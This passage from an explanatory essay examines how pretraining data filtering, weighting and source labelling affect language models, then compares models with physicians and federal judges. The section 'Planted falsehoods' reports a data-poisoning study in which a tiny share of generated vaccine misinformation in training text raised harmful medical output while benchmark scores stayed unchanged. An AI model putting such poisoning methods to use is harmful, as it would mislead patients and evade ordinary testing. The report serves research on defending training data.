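Wettig and colleagues then measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from the kinds of page it favors rather than from picking good pages of each kind. They copied each filter's proportions of topics and formats but chose the pages within them at random. Models with 1 billion parameters trained on these pages kept 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on nine benchmarks, and 35% of DCLM's. So FineWeb-Edu helps on these tests mainly by taking more text from categories such as academic writing about science, and only a little by choosing sound health articles over poor ones.

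Writing style also affects which pages the filter keeps. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) in which rephrasing documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision on about 7% of them. That share is small, so the classifier responds to more than style.

Hojel and colleagues used their own labels to select 433 billion tokens of scientific medical text, less than 2% of their corpus, that was labeled as technically correct and as showing reasoning. They then finished training a 2.3-billion-parameter model on this text and compared the result with finishing the training on DCLM's general web text.

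| Text used in the last part of training | Medical questions from MMLU | US medical licensing questions |
|---|---|---|
| General web text chosen by the DCLM filter | 31.0% | 25.9% |
| Medical text chosen by labels | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| Medical text chosen by labels and the DCLM filter | 39.2% | 30.1% |

Random guessing scores about 25%. The medical text alone improved scores little, even though a model had labelled it technically correct. Adding a filter for clear answers to questions improved them much more. That filter may have selected better medicine, or just text that more closely resembles an exam. Either way, scores this low are almost no evidence about clinical judgment.

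### Weighting and labelling

A developer can also show the model some kinds of page more often than others instead of discarding pages. This changes a group's share of the text, *P*(*g*), in the mixture formula. If practitioners write 10% of the text and the developer samples their pages six times as often as the rest, the ratio of their text to everyone else's rises from 1:9 to 6:9, and their share rises to 40%. In the worked example, this raises the probability of B, the answer practitioners prefer, from 36% to 54%, so a model near temperature zero now gives B without any cue in the prompt.

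Which pages a filter should favour depends on the test used to judge the model. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on random mixtures of topics and formats, then used the results to predict which mixture would work best. They capped each category's growth at 6.5 times. For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the best mixture raised academic writing from 2.7% to 16.8%. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it cut academic writing to 1.9% and raised tutorials from 3.6% to 20.2%. Neither test measures professional judgment.

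Weights chosen to suit both tests at once raised the average score of a model with 1 billion parameters from 51.6% to 54.6%. The average was 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu's filter and 56.2% with the two methods together.

Labelling keeps every page but attaches a source label, a tag indicating the page's origin or quality. The user or developer then adds the tag for good text to the prompt. In the formula, the tag is evidence about the writer, just as register is. The strength of that evidence depends on how accurately pages were labelled.

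Suppose a classifier tags 80% of practitioners' documents and wrongly tags 10% of lay documents. With the 90:10 split, practitioners wrote 8 of every 17 tagged documents, so a perfect imitator that sees the tag gives them a weight of 47%, and answer B gets 58%. Training only on the tagged documents gives the same 58% but discards 83% of the text. A model trained on all the text, with tags, can still learn grammar, facts and patients' ways of describing symptoms from all of it.

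Wettig and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues (2025) improved a model's performance by giving it information about each page's source during pretraining. An expert persona prompt, which tells a model to answer as a specialist, gives a similar cue, but without a label that the model learned to associate with particular documents during training.

### The three remedies compared on robots

*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) directly compares filtering, weighting and labelling in robotics. It studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements and, like language models, learn by imitation. The training data were 5,000 demonstrations in which people steered a simulated robot, sometimes hesitating or taking detours.

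Yan and colleagues scored the demonstrations by how steadily the robot made progress toward its goal, then used the scores in three ways:

- Filtering kept the better half of the data and repeated it to match the amount of training.
- Weighting made moments of good progress count for more in training.
- Labelling kept everything and added a quality tag from 1 to 5 to the instruction.

The developers applied all three methods to the same three base models. Each model then received further training on 354 demonstrations of 24 target tasks, and attempted those tasks 1,200 times. For the labelling method, they put tag 5 on all the later demonstrations and used it during the test.

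One version of labelling, which gives each whole demonstration a single tag, had a higher success rate than plain imitation in all three models. The rate rose from 57.4% to 58.0% in the first, from 5.1% to 8.8% in the second and from 25.8% to 27.8% in the third. But no method was best in all three models. Labelling and weighting were about equal in the first model and ahead of filtering, and labelling was best in the second, when results were averaged over the different ways of scoring. In the third, filtering beat labelling in every matched comparison.

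These differences are fragile. When Yan and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds per model, labelling beat plain imitation in six of nine runs, tied in one and lost in two. In a test on a real robot, labelling succeeded in 32.5% of attempts and plain imitation in 31.7%.

The results on later training matter more for chatbots, which all go through post-training. In the second model, adding tag 5 at test time lowered success by 2.4 points if the later training had left the tag out, and raised it by 1.9 points if the later training had included it. The third model showed the opposite pattern. Later training may therefore remove or change the effect of a source label learned in pretraining.

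Robots are also an easy case, because a simulator records whether an object is getting closer to its goal. Nobody has a comparable measure of progress for an essay on foreign policy. Even for robots, the version of the score used for these labels correlated at only 0.53 with human ratings of the same demonstrations.

### Training on everything

All three remedies are based on the assumption that poor text does harm. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* by comparing filtered text with the raw crawl. They trained models with between 15 million and 7 billion parameters on random samples from a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, repeating the text many times where that helped.

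The mildest of five filters kept 50.4% of a sample of 670 million tokens, and the strictest, DCLM's full procedure, kept 2.1%. Training on the unfiltered text gave the worst predictions of held-out text when computing power was low, but the best predictions in models with at least 330 million parameters after enough training. The smallest model showed no sign of ever doing better with unfiltered text than with text from the four milder filters.

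The unfiltered sample contains all the text in the filtered ones, so a model that can learn despite the rest has more to learn from. Scarcity also contributes to this result, because the strictest filter left about 14 million tokens, which training a large model soon uses up. Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to be important for developers with limited computing power and plenty of web text.

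They estimate that training on the full collection would start to give better results than training on text filtered by RefinedWeb, one of the milder filters, at around 10³⁰ computing operations. They put the largest training runs so far near 5 × 10²⁶, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030. This is a long extrapolation, because their biggest sample was 10 billion tokens, or one part in 24,000 of the collection. The estimate does not cover stricter filters such as DCLM's.

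Mohri and colleagues also added junk on purpose, either random strings of letters or real web pages with their words shuffled. Both made small models worse. In a model with 330 million parameters, shuffled pages eventually improved predictions of normal text in every case but one, where the junk was eight times the size of the original sample and the model was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

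The mixture formula explains why such junk does so little damage. A few words are enough to distinguish a shuffled page from normal prose, so the weight on shuffled pages falls almost to zero when the prompt is normal prose. Before the first word, there is no text to distinguish them by, and Mohri and colleagues found that the benefit of the shuffled pages did disappear for the first token of a document.

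Capacity matters because what a model learns about junk takes up space. Mohri and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that when different kinds of data have inputs that never overlap, a big enough model predicts each kind as well as the noise allows. A model that is too small has to lose accuracy on some of them. This fits an earlier experiment with artificial data. According to Mohri and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that junk significantly reduced how much knowledge a model could store.

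### False text that looks like good text

A false statement in a normal sentence is more harmful. Mohri and colleagues give the example "The capital of France is Copenhagen". It matches the true sentence up to the last word, so nothing in the prompt favours one group of writers over the other. If 30% of the documents that contain "The capital of France is" continue with "Copenhagen", a larger model only gets closer to giving that answer 30% of the time.

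The amount of amateur text matters less than how much of it sounds professional but gives different answers than professionals would. A forum post full of slang is easy to tell from a textbook, so a large model can learn how patients talk without giving a patient's answer to a clinical question. A wellness site that copies the tone of a hospital leaflet is much harder to tell from professional writing, and a filter that responds to tone is likely to keep it.

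To check how common false text is, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages that shared keywords with MMLU exam questions. They then used GPT-5 mini to classify each page as supporting the correct answer, refuting it or doing neither. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 refuted it. The averages were 2.67 and 0.17 in college biology, 2.03 and 0.14 in astronomy, and 5.89 and 0.00 in world religions.

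In medical genetics, about 92% of the pages that took a side were right. The other 8% or so would hardly affect a model sampled near temperature zero, although most pages could still be wrong on individual questions despite that average.

The choice of subjects probably makes the web look more reliable than it is. Mohri and colleagues favoured subjects with very rare keywords, which made relevant pages easier to find. People who use the name of a rare gene mutation usually know something about genetics. Popular misconceptions are about colds, diets and back pain, and people write about those in everyday words.

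The questions are also exam questions, each with one agreed answer that a page can support or refute. A physician deciding whether to operate on a frail 85-year-old needs to weigh risks that differ between patients, and there may be no page that states the right answer.

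## Medicine: clinical sources, health forums and physicians' answers

Physicians' notes about their patients rarely reach the web because they contain private health information. Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, explain that US privacy law requires a special agreement before researchers can send such notes to a company like OpenAI. Most tests of medical models therefore use exam questions or published diagnostic puzzles. The medical text that developers can easily collect consists of journal articles and guidelines, some of them behind paywalls, and many health sites, news stories and forum posts. Unlike the private notes, this text mostly records what physicians recommend in general rather than what they did for a particular patient.

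In 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues estimated that 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile came from sources that nobody vets, according to AMPLYFI's *Data Poisoning*. The Pile is an open training set that mixes web pages with books and research papers. Like the page formats in Common Crawl, the 27.4% figure is only a rough guide to how much of the text lay people wrote.

### Planted falsehoods

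Alber and colleagues also tested how little false text it takes to change a model's answers. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The 2,000 articles this took cost $5 to generate. Harmful content in the output rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, as *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the damage. A separate program that compared answers with a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful ones.

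The planted share looks tiny because it is a share of all the training data. If 0.01% of that data were about vaccines, a million planted tokens would be about a tenth of the text about vaccines, and that is the share that matters when somebody asks about them.

In the experiment described in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), the researchers planted the false text themselves. The experiment therefore shows that training is vulnerable to a deliberate attack, but it doesn't measure how ordinary lay writing affects a model. Real forum posts disagree with each other and attract corrections, so they should do less damage than 2,000 planted articles that all agree.

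### The same models, hospital notes and forum posts

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested what models do with false claims in the prompt, in a study for *The Lancet Digital Health*. They ran more than 3.4 million prompts on 20 models, according to Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' institution, gives nine models and more than a million prompts.) The basic prompt asked a model to identify any medically incorrect or fabricated information in a text. As *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes, the texts came from three sources:

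- Real hospital discharge notes, in each of which two physicians had inserted one false recommendation.
- 140 posts containing health misinformation, which physicians chose from more than 760 on public forums.
- Invented clinical scenarios, 300 in all, which physicians had checked for realism.

Dennstädt reports that, with the basic prompt, the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of cases when it was in a discharge note and 8.9% when it was in a forum post. Acceptance was also low for the invented scenarios. The overall rate was about 32%, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

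Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The mixture formula would predict some of this. Physicians seldom put nonsense in a discharge note, so a good predictor of text should treat the style of a note as evidence that its advice is sound, even though anyone can copy that style.

However, the comparison between notes and posts doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the false claims also differed. The forum posts contained well-known rumours that many people have debunked online, such as the benefits of rectal garlic. The notes contained obscure, harmless-sounding advice, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus or avoiding citrus before a laboratory test. Probably nobody has refuted the citrus claim online. The invented scenarios are also a problem for Klang's explanation,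 because physicians had validated them too, yet the models mostly rejected their false claims.

Better evidence comes from prompts that kept the claim but changed the argument for it. When the prompt added that a senior clinician endorsed the claim, acceptance rose in the discharge notes and the invented scenarios, but not materially in the forum posts. When it added that many people supported the claim, overall acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points, to about one in eight. These results are consistent with models treating a practitioner's endorsement as a sign of truth and popularity as a sign of a myth. But most of the other bad arguments also lowered acceptance or left it about the same, so models may treat an obviously weak argument as a warning sign in itself.

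Larger models generally accepted fewer of the false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, accepted 10.6%. Models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. More medical text should have helped if the only problem were that lay writers outnumber practitioners. The extra training may have made these models more likely to accept claims written in clinical language without making them better at checking those claims, although differences in model size could also explain the result.

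### Answers to open-ended questions

Models do much better when they write the medical advice themselves. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 grading criteria. *Dissecting HealthBench* credits the criteria to 262 physicians from 60 countries. The conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A model writes the next reply in each conversation, and another model, GPT-4.1, grades it against criteria specific to that conversation. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

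OpenAI also had physicians write replies, with and without drafts from a model. Physicians who worked from drafts by September 2024 models could improve them, while those who worked alone scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians' replies. Scores continued to rise, and OpenAI's chart shows 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

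A model that averaged physicians' answers with those from a health forum should not beat physicians on physicians' own criteria. So although lay writers outnumber physicians, that no longer seems to be much of an obstacle for strong chatbots answering this kind of question. Post-training probably explains a good part of this.

The comparison still favours the models. Physicians don't normally write chat messages, as OpenAI acknowledges, and a rubric with a dozen criteria rewards a long, comprehensive reply over the three sentences a busy doctor might send. Developers can also train models against rubrics like these. The rubrics list what physicians think a good answer should include, which is part of the profession's official account of how it works. A high score shows that a model's answer meets that standard, but not that the model would decide as a physician would with the patient in the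 room.

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is closer to clinical work. It has 525 tasks in consultation, documentation and research, selected from 15,079 conversations that physicians had with models, according to Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*. The score for each task is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{all positive points available}}$$

Some criteria carry negative points. If a rubric gives 10 points for recognising an emergency, 5 for naming the right test and −8 for suggesting a dangerous drug, a reply that does all three scores 7 out of a possible 15, or 47%.

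The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 alone and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product with its own search of the medical literature. About a third of the tasks came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI deliberately over-represented the hardest conversations. If anything, this selection should put the models at a disadvantage.

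Testing choices can produce a difference as large as GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead over the physicians. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's multi-agent system scored 62.7 when GPT-5.4 graded it and 65.9 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. In 115 of the 525 tasks, the user sends a follow-up message, and some testing software passes only the last message to the model. Passing the whole conversation raised their system's score by 5 to 6 points. The 15-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians is harder to explain this way, unless the grader gives higher scores to the way models write.

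The newest results come from *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares 22 models on several medical tests. It dropped the original HealthBench because scores no longer separated the models well. On HealthBench Professional, it sorted the tasks by the kind of work they involve:

| Kind of work | Median of the ten top-ranked models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 69.1 | 82.0 |
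| Medical understanding | 60.5 | 63.7 |
| Clinical decision-making | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| Safety and ethics | 48.8 | 62.5 |
| Medical calculation | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| Assessment and diagnosis | 59.1 | 67.7 |
| Treatment planning and implementation | 53.0 | 63.3 |

All ten models scored higher on communication than on decision-making, and higher on diagnosis than on treatment. This fits the idea that models are weaker where practitioners publish less, since explanations for patients are among the most common kinds of medical text on the web, and reasoning about which treatment to give a particular patient is among the rarest. The evidence is weak, because the decision tasks may simply be harder. Physicians' scores on the same categories would help show whether they are.

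There is less evidence from real care. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, physicians tried it in 6,924 conversations during their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. The test had no comparison group and did not track patient outcomes. The public seems to benefit less. Reuters mentions a study in *Nature Medicine* in which asking AI about symptoms was no better than a standard internet search at helping patients make health decisions.

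### When the textbook was wrong

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood by entering a blood test result into an equation. Mensah (2026) explains in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* that for years the usual equations included a race coefficient, which artificially raised the estimate for people of African descent. If the coefficient adds 16%, a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise be 55 gets 64. Values below 60 are a common sign of chronic kidney disease, so a doctor who sees 64 may miss the disease. In 2021, a consensus statement recommended equations without race.

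In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each. When asked how to calculate kidney function, ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes used race even though the question didn't mention it, and some answers included false claims about Black people's muscle mass to justify this. For lung capacity, the models adjusted for race only when the question was about a Black man or woman.

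Lay writers are an unlikely source for these formulas, since few people without medical training have ever written down an equation for kidney function. The models were repeating what physicians had taught each other. European and American lung specialists endorsed lung function equations without race only in 2023, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, which also reports that some groups still urge caution because removing race might worsen disparities.

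By contrast, all four models rejected the myth that white people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback in post-training may have corrected the models on sensitive questions where the misinformation is well known. An error in a clinical formula is less obvious, and the people best placed to notice it may have learned the same formula. All four models also made false claims about racial differences in skin thickness, and an earlier study had found the same false belief among medical students and residents.

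This is clear evidence that a wrong professional consensus can reach a model. Neither a practitioner cue nor more of the same textbooks would have helped, because both would have produced the same formula. The error was a consistent rule, the kind that Krestnikov's small models failed to correct in training. Old text also stays online after a profession revises its position. Models learn from decades of articles with the race coefficient and only a few years of articles without it, so a model may keep giving the old answer until post-training corrects it.

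Later studies have tested related biases rather than these formulas, with mixed results. Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine* reports that when researchers had reasoning models write patient cases, o3-mini misrepresented the racial distribution of 78% of the conditions and DeepSeek-R1 misrepresented 89%, compared with 67% for GPT-4. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* includes one study in which GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups, and another in which its diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly by race.

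### Who needs a hospital bed

Williams and colleagues had records of physicians' decisions from 251,401 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. They ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature zero, gave them the patient's history and physical examination from the doctor's first note, and asked whether the patient needed to be admitted to hospital, needed a scan or X-ray, and needed antibiotics. A resident doctor with two years of postgraduate training answered the same questions from the same parts of the notes.

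In each sample of 1,000 visits chosen to reflect the department's normal mix, this is how many patients each would have admitted, scanned or given antibiotics:

| Decision | Hospital's records | Resident | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told "only if absolutely required" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 238 | 230 | 951 | 805 | 680 |
| Scan or X-ray | 630 | 636 | 933 | 750 | 631 |
| Antibiotics | 172 | 238 | 804 | 223 | 187 |

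GPT-4 would have admitted more than three times as many patients as the hospital did. It missed only one of the 238 patients the hospital admitted, but it agreed with the hospital's decision in 43% of all cases, or 58% with the best of four prompts, compared with 83% for the resident.

Williams and colleagues point out that real decisions also depend on the patient's wishes, bed availability and support at home. The resident didn't have this information either, yet recommended admission for almost the right number of people. A doctor who has worked in hospitals has some idea of how many patients go home, which a textbook on the danger signs of chest pain is unlikely to teach.

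Another experiment from the same group supports this explanation. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 which of two emergency patients was the more urgent case. It was right 89% of the time and performed comparably to a physician on a subsample of 500 pairs. So GPT-4 could rank patients by urgency quite well, but it set the threshold for admission far too low. Medical writing covers the signs and symptoms needed for ranking in detail, but physicians learn where to set the threshold mostly from practice.

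On antibiotics, however, GPT-4 recommended treatment less often than the resident and agreed with the hospital slightly more often, in 82% of cases against 78%. One possible reason is that public advice warns against overusing antibiotics, while cautious advice about chest pain is to keep the patient in hospital. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 would have given antibiotics to 804 patients.

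The excess admissions also have possible explanations other than unwritten judgment. Post-training may have made the models err on the side of safety, and the first prompt included no downside to admitting someone unnecessarily. Instructing GPT-4 to recommend care only when absolutely required reduced its admissions, but they were still almost three times the hospital's number. The same instruction brought its total number of scans to within one of the hospital's, but often for the wrong patients, since agreement stayed at 74%.

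The hospital's decisions aren't always right either. A senior emergency physician reviewed a tenth of the cases and agreed with the resident on 79% of them. Some of the patients GPT-4 recommended admitting may have been better off in hospital, but the records of the department's decisions can't show which ones.

Both models are long out of date, and newer tests mostly grade models against experts' criteria instead of recorded decisions. PhysicianBench, one of the tests in *InclusionMed*, has models retrieve information, place orders and write notes in a simulated record system for 100 cases. On this test, eight of the ten top-ranked models did worse on treatment than on diagnosis, as all ten had on HealthBench Professional. Some of these failures were in carrying out a decision rather than making it. The median failure rate was highest, at 17.4%, for steps that required the model to act.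 The results don't show whether today's models still admit too many patients.

Medicine therefore offers only suggestive evidence that models lack practitioners' judgment because practitioners never wrote it down. Training on hospital records would test this directly, because the records show whom physicians sent home. But older records would also contain kidney results with the race coefficient already applied, so training that teaches a model where physicians set their thresholds could also reintroduce an error they have since corrected.

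## Law: federal judges, law students and language models on the same cases

Judges publish many of their decisions in individual cases and explain them at length, which physicians almost never do. The legal text used to train language models therefore contains a lot of practitioners' own writing. If models lacked practitioners' judgment only because practitioners write too little, models should imitate judges fairly well.

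A written opinion may leave out what actually decided the case. A formalist judge applies the relevant statutes and precedents (earlier decisions on the same legal question) even when the result seems unfair. A realist judge also weighs morality, policy or sympathy, and may depart from the rules to avoid a bad result. The legal realists, a movement of the early 20th century, argued that judges often decide this way even when their opinions suggest otherwise. If so, opinions are part of the profession's official account of how it decides cases, and a model could imitate them perfectly while deciding cases differently from the judges who wrote them.

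Published cases can't easily show which description is right, because no two have the same facts and most disputes end without a published opinion. Some researchers instead give many judges the same case and change a few details.

### A war crimes appeal with two defendants

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military leader had supplied an army that committed atrocities against civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding those crimes. The judges had an hour to decide whether to uphold the conviction. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his support toward the crimes.

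Half of the judges received a precedent holding that specific direction is unnecessary, which favours upholding the conviction. The others received one holding that it is necessary, which favours reversing it. Spamann and Klöhn also invented two defendants. Ante Horvat regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while Borislav Vuković mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither man's character is legally relevant to whether he is guilty of aiding a crime.

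The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character.

In Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making?* (2024), 91 students from elite US law schools did the opposite. Their decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy.

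Thirty-one judges across four versions of a case is a small sample. But in *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries, and again the effect of precedent was barely detectable. They estimated that it was smaller than the effect of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedents in these experiments were persuasive rather than binding, so judges could lawfully ignore them.

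### GPT-4o on the same appeal

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the appeal to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began. They ran it 25 times on each of the four versions, at a temperature of 0.7. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model, so they gave it summaries of those two and the full text of everything else. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences and effects Posner and Saran report.

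| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o followed the precedent to some extent and showed no significant response to the defendant's character, much like the students. Most of its disagreement with the judges came from the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent that favoured conviction. GPT-4o upheld that conviction every time, 60 percentage points more often than the judges. In the other three versions, its rate was within 16 points of theirs.

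Oddly, the judges upheld the sympathetic man's conviction twice as often when the precedent favored him as when it went against him. No theory of judging predicts this, and with about eight judges per version, it may be due to chance.

GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 76% of runs even when the precedent favoured reversal, compared with 60% for the students. Appeals courts uphold most of the decisions they review, so Posner and Saran suspect that the model leans toward the usual outcome.

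GPT-4o voted like the students, but its written explanations were closer to the judges', with even more emphasis on precedent and less on policy. It cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for judges and 63% for students. It never discussed how the ruling might affect future behaviour, while judges raised such policy considerations 16% of the time and students 63%.

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with other models and temperature settings. In 12 of these replications, the model was closer on average to the students than to the judges. The two exceptions were both runs of GPT-4.1. At a temperature of 1.0, it was within 7 points of the judges on average and favoured the sympathetic defendant. But at 0.7, sympathy had no effect on its decisions, and it tended to rule against the precedent.

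At the lower temperature, Gemini 3 Pro was 60 points from the judges and 33 points from the students, so it was closer to the students but still far from them. A program that always followed the precedent would be about 58 points from the judges and 34 from the students. Gemini 3 Pro therefore probably followed the precedent almost every time, unlike the students.

Some of the newer models did respond to sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that these models noticed subtle cues that GPT-4o's summaries had left out. This explanation doesn't fit their description of the materials, in which the details about the defendant's character appear only in the agreed facts and the two sides' briefs. GPT-4o received all of those in full.

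### Prompts that failed to produce a realist

Posner and Saran then tried to get GPT-4o to decide more like the judges by asking it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted that 18 would uphold the conviction in each of three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so neither the precedent nor the defendant changed its prediction much.

Next they told GPT-4o that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too. Its average distance from the judges fell from 21 points to 18 because the prompt removed the effect of precedent, but sympathy still had no effect. In its explanations, the model mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation and then dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt.

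Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges with different philosophies rule on trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. For the version of the war crimes appeal with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent favouring conviction, GPT-4o reasonably predicted that two of the judges would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when told to adopt each philosophy and decide the case itself, it upheld the conviction every time. As a realist, it wrote that the rule was good policy and then applied it.

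Only one of Posner and Saran's prompts made the defendant's character affect GPT-4o's answers. In it, they asked the model to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court had been right. They write that this brought GPT-4o closer to the judges, but by their description it endorsed the conviction of the sympathetic defendant more often, whereas the judges were harder on the unsympathetic one. They call the same pattern reversed when it appears in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unless they misdescribed the result, none of their prompts produced the kind of sympathy that the judges showed.

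These are failures of one older model on one case. They concern instructions to decide in a certain way, so they don't show whether expert persona prompts improve answers in general.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, tested 61 federal judges on a car accident, a more ordinary case for them than a war crimes appeal. A woman was severely injured while her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would have given her the full amount, but Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000. The accident happened in one of these states and both friends lived in the other, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied.

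The answer depended on which state the court was in. Under Wyoming's simple rule, courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Under South Dakota's more flexible standard, they apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied which of the two people was more sympathetic, but this had no detectable effect on the judges.

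In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the case 200 times. It chose the legally correct state, as Klerman and Spamann define it, every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges.

| Court | Law calls for | Judges who followed the law | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | No cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
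| South Dakota (standard) | No cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |

Posner and Saran think that many judges were averse to the cap. The law called for a cap in 28 of the 61 cases, but the judges applied one in only 19. A judge who reads about a disfigured victim may think it unjust to cut her compensation by two thirds, whatever she or the driver is like as a person. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar caps. The two Wyoming judges who avoided the cap when the rule required it both invoked a public policy exception.

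This explains only some of the departures. Ten judges applied the cap when the law did not call for it, the opposite of what a judge averse to the cap would do. Judges applied it in 32% of the cases where the law called for it and 30% of the cases where the law did not.

Confusion about which residence counts seems to have played a large part. The driver moved to another state after the accident, but judges are supposed to go by where people lived when it happened. Of the 17 South Dakota judges who avoided a cap that the law called for, nine got this wrong, and none mentioned the cap. GPT-4o, which Posner and Saran had tested earlier, made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong answers.

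Whether the South Dakota judges were wrong is also debatable. Klerman and Spamann argue that the state's courts have in effect turned the standard into a rule favouring the state where both people live, but Posner and Saran disagree. The legal guide that South Dakota follows says only that the shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship. It also lists other connections, such as where the injury occurred, and commentary allows a court to consider which state has the better law. One judge chose Kansas law on the respectable ground that the accident, the rental car and the medical treatment were all in Kansas.

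If South Dakota's standard allows either answer, only the Wyoming cases can be used to judge who followed the law. The judges followed it in 10 of those 13 cases (77%). GPT-5 still did better, but the gap is less than half as large as when the South Dakota cases are included, and it is based on only 13 judges.

Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, GPT-4o did so in 90% of its runs, and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. GPT-4.1 scored 50%, almost the same as the judges, but for a different reason. It always applied the law of the state where both people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case.

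### The official account as an explanation

Posner and Saran think that the models have learned the official account of judging. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Language models imitate the text they learn from.
2. Most text about judging, from school civics courses to judges' own opinions, presents judges as applying clear rules with little discretion.
3. Real judges are often influenced by other things, such as sympathy for a defendant.
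4. Judges leave these influences out of their opinions, so training on more opinions would not teach a model to respond to them.

A model trained this way would decide cases the way judges claim to. Posner called the gap between public justifications and actual decisions the "paradox of the official story" in a lecture described in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (University of Chicago Law School, 2026).

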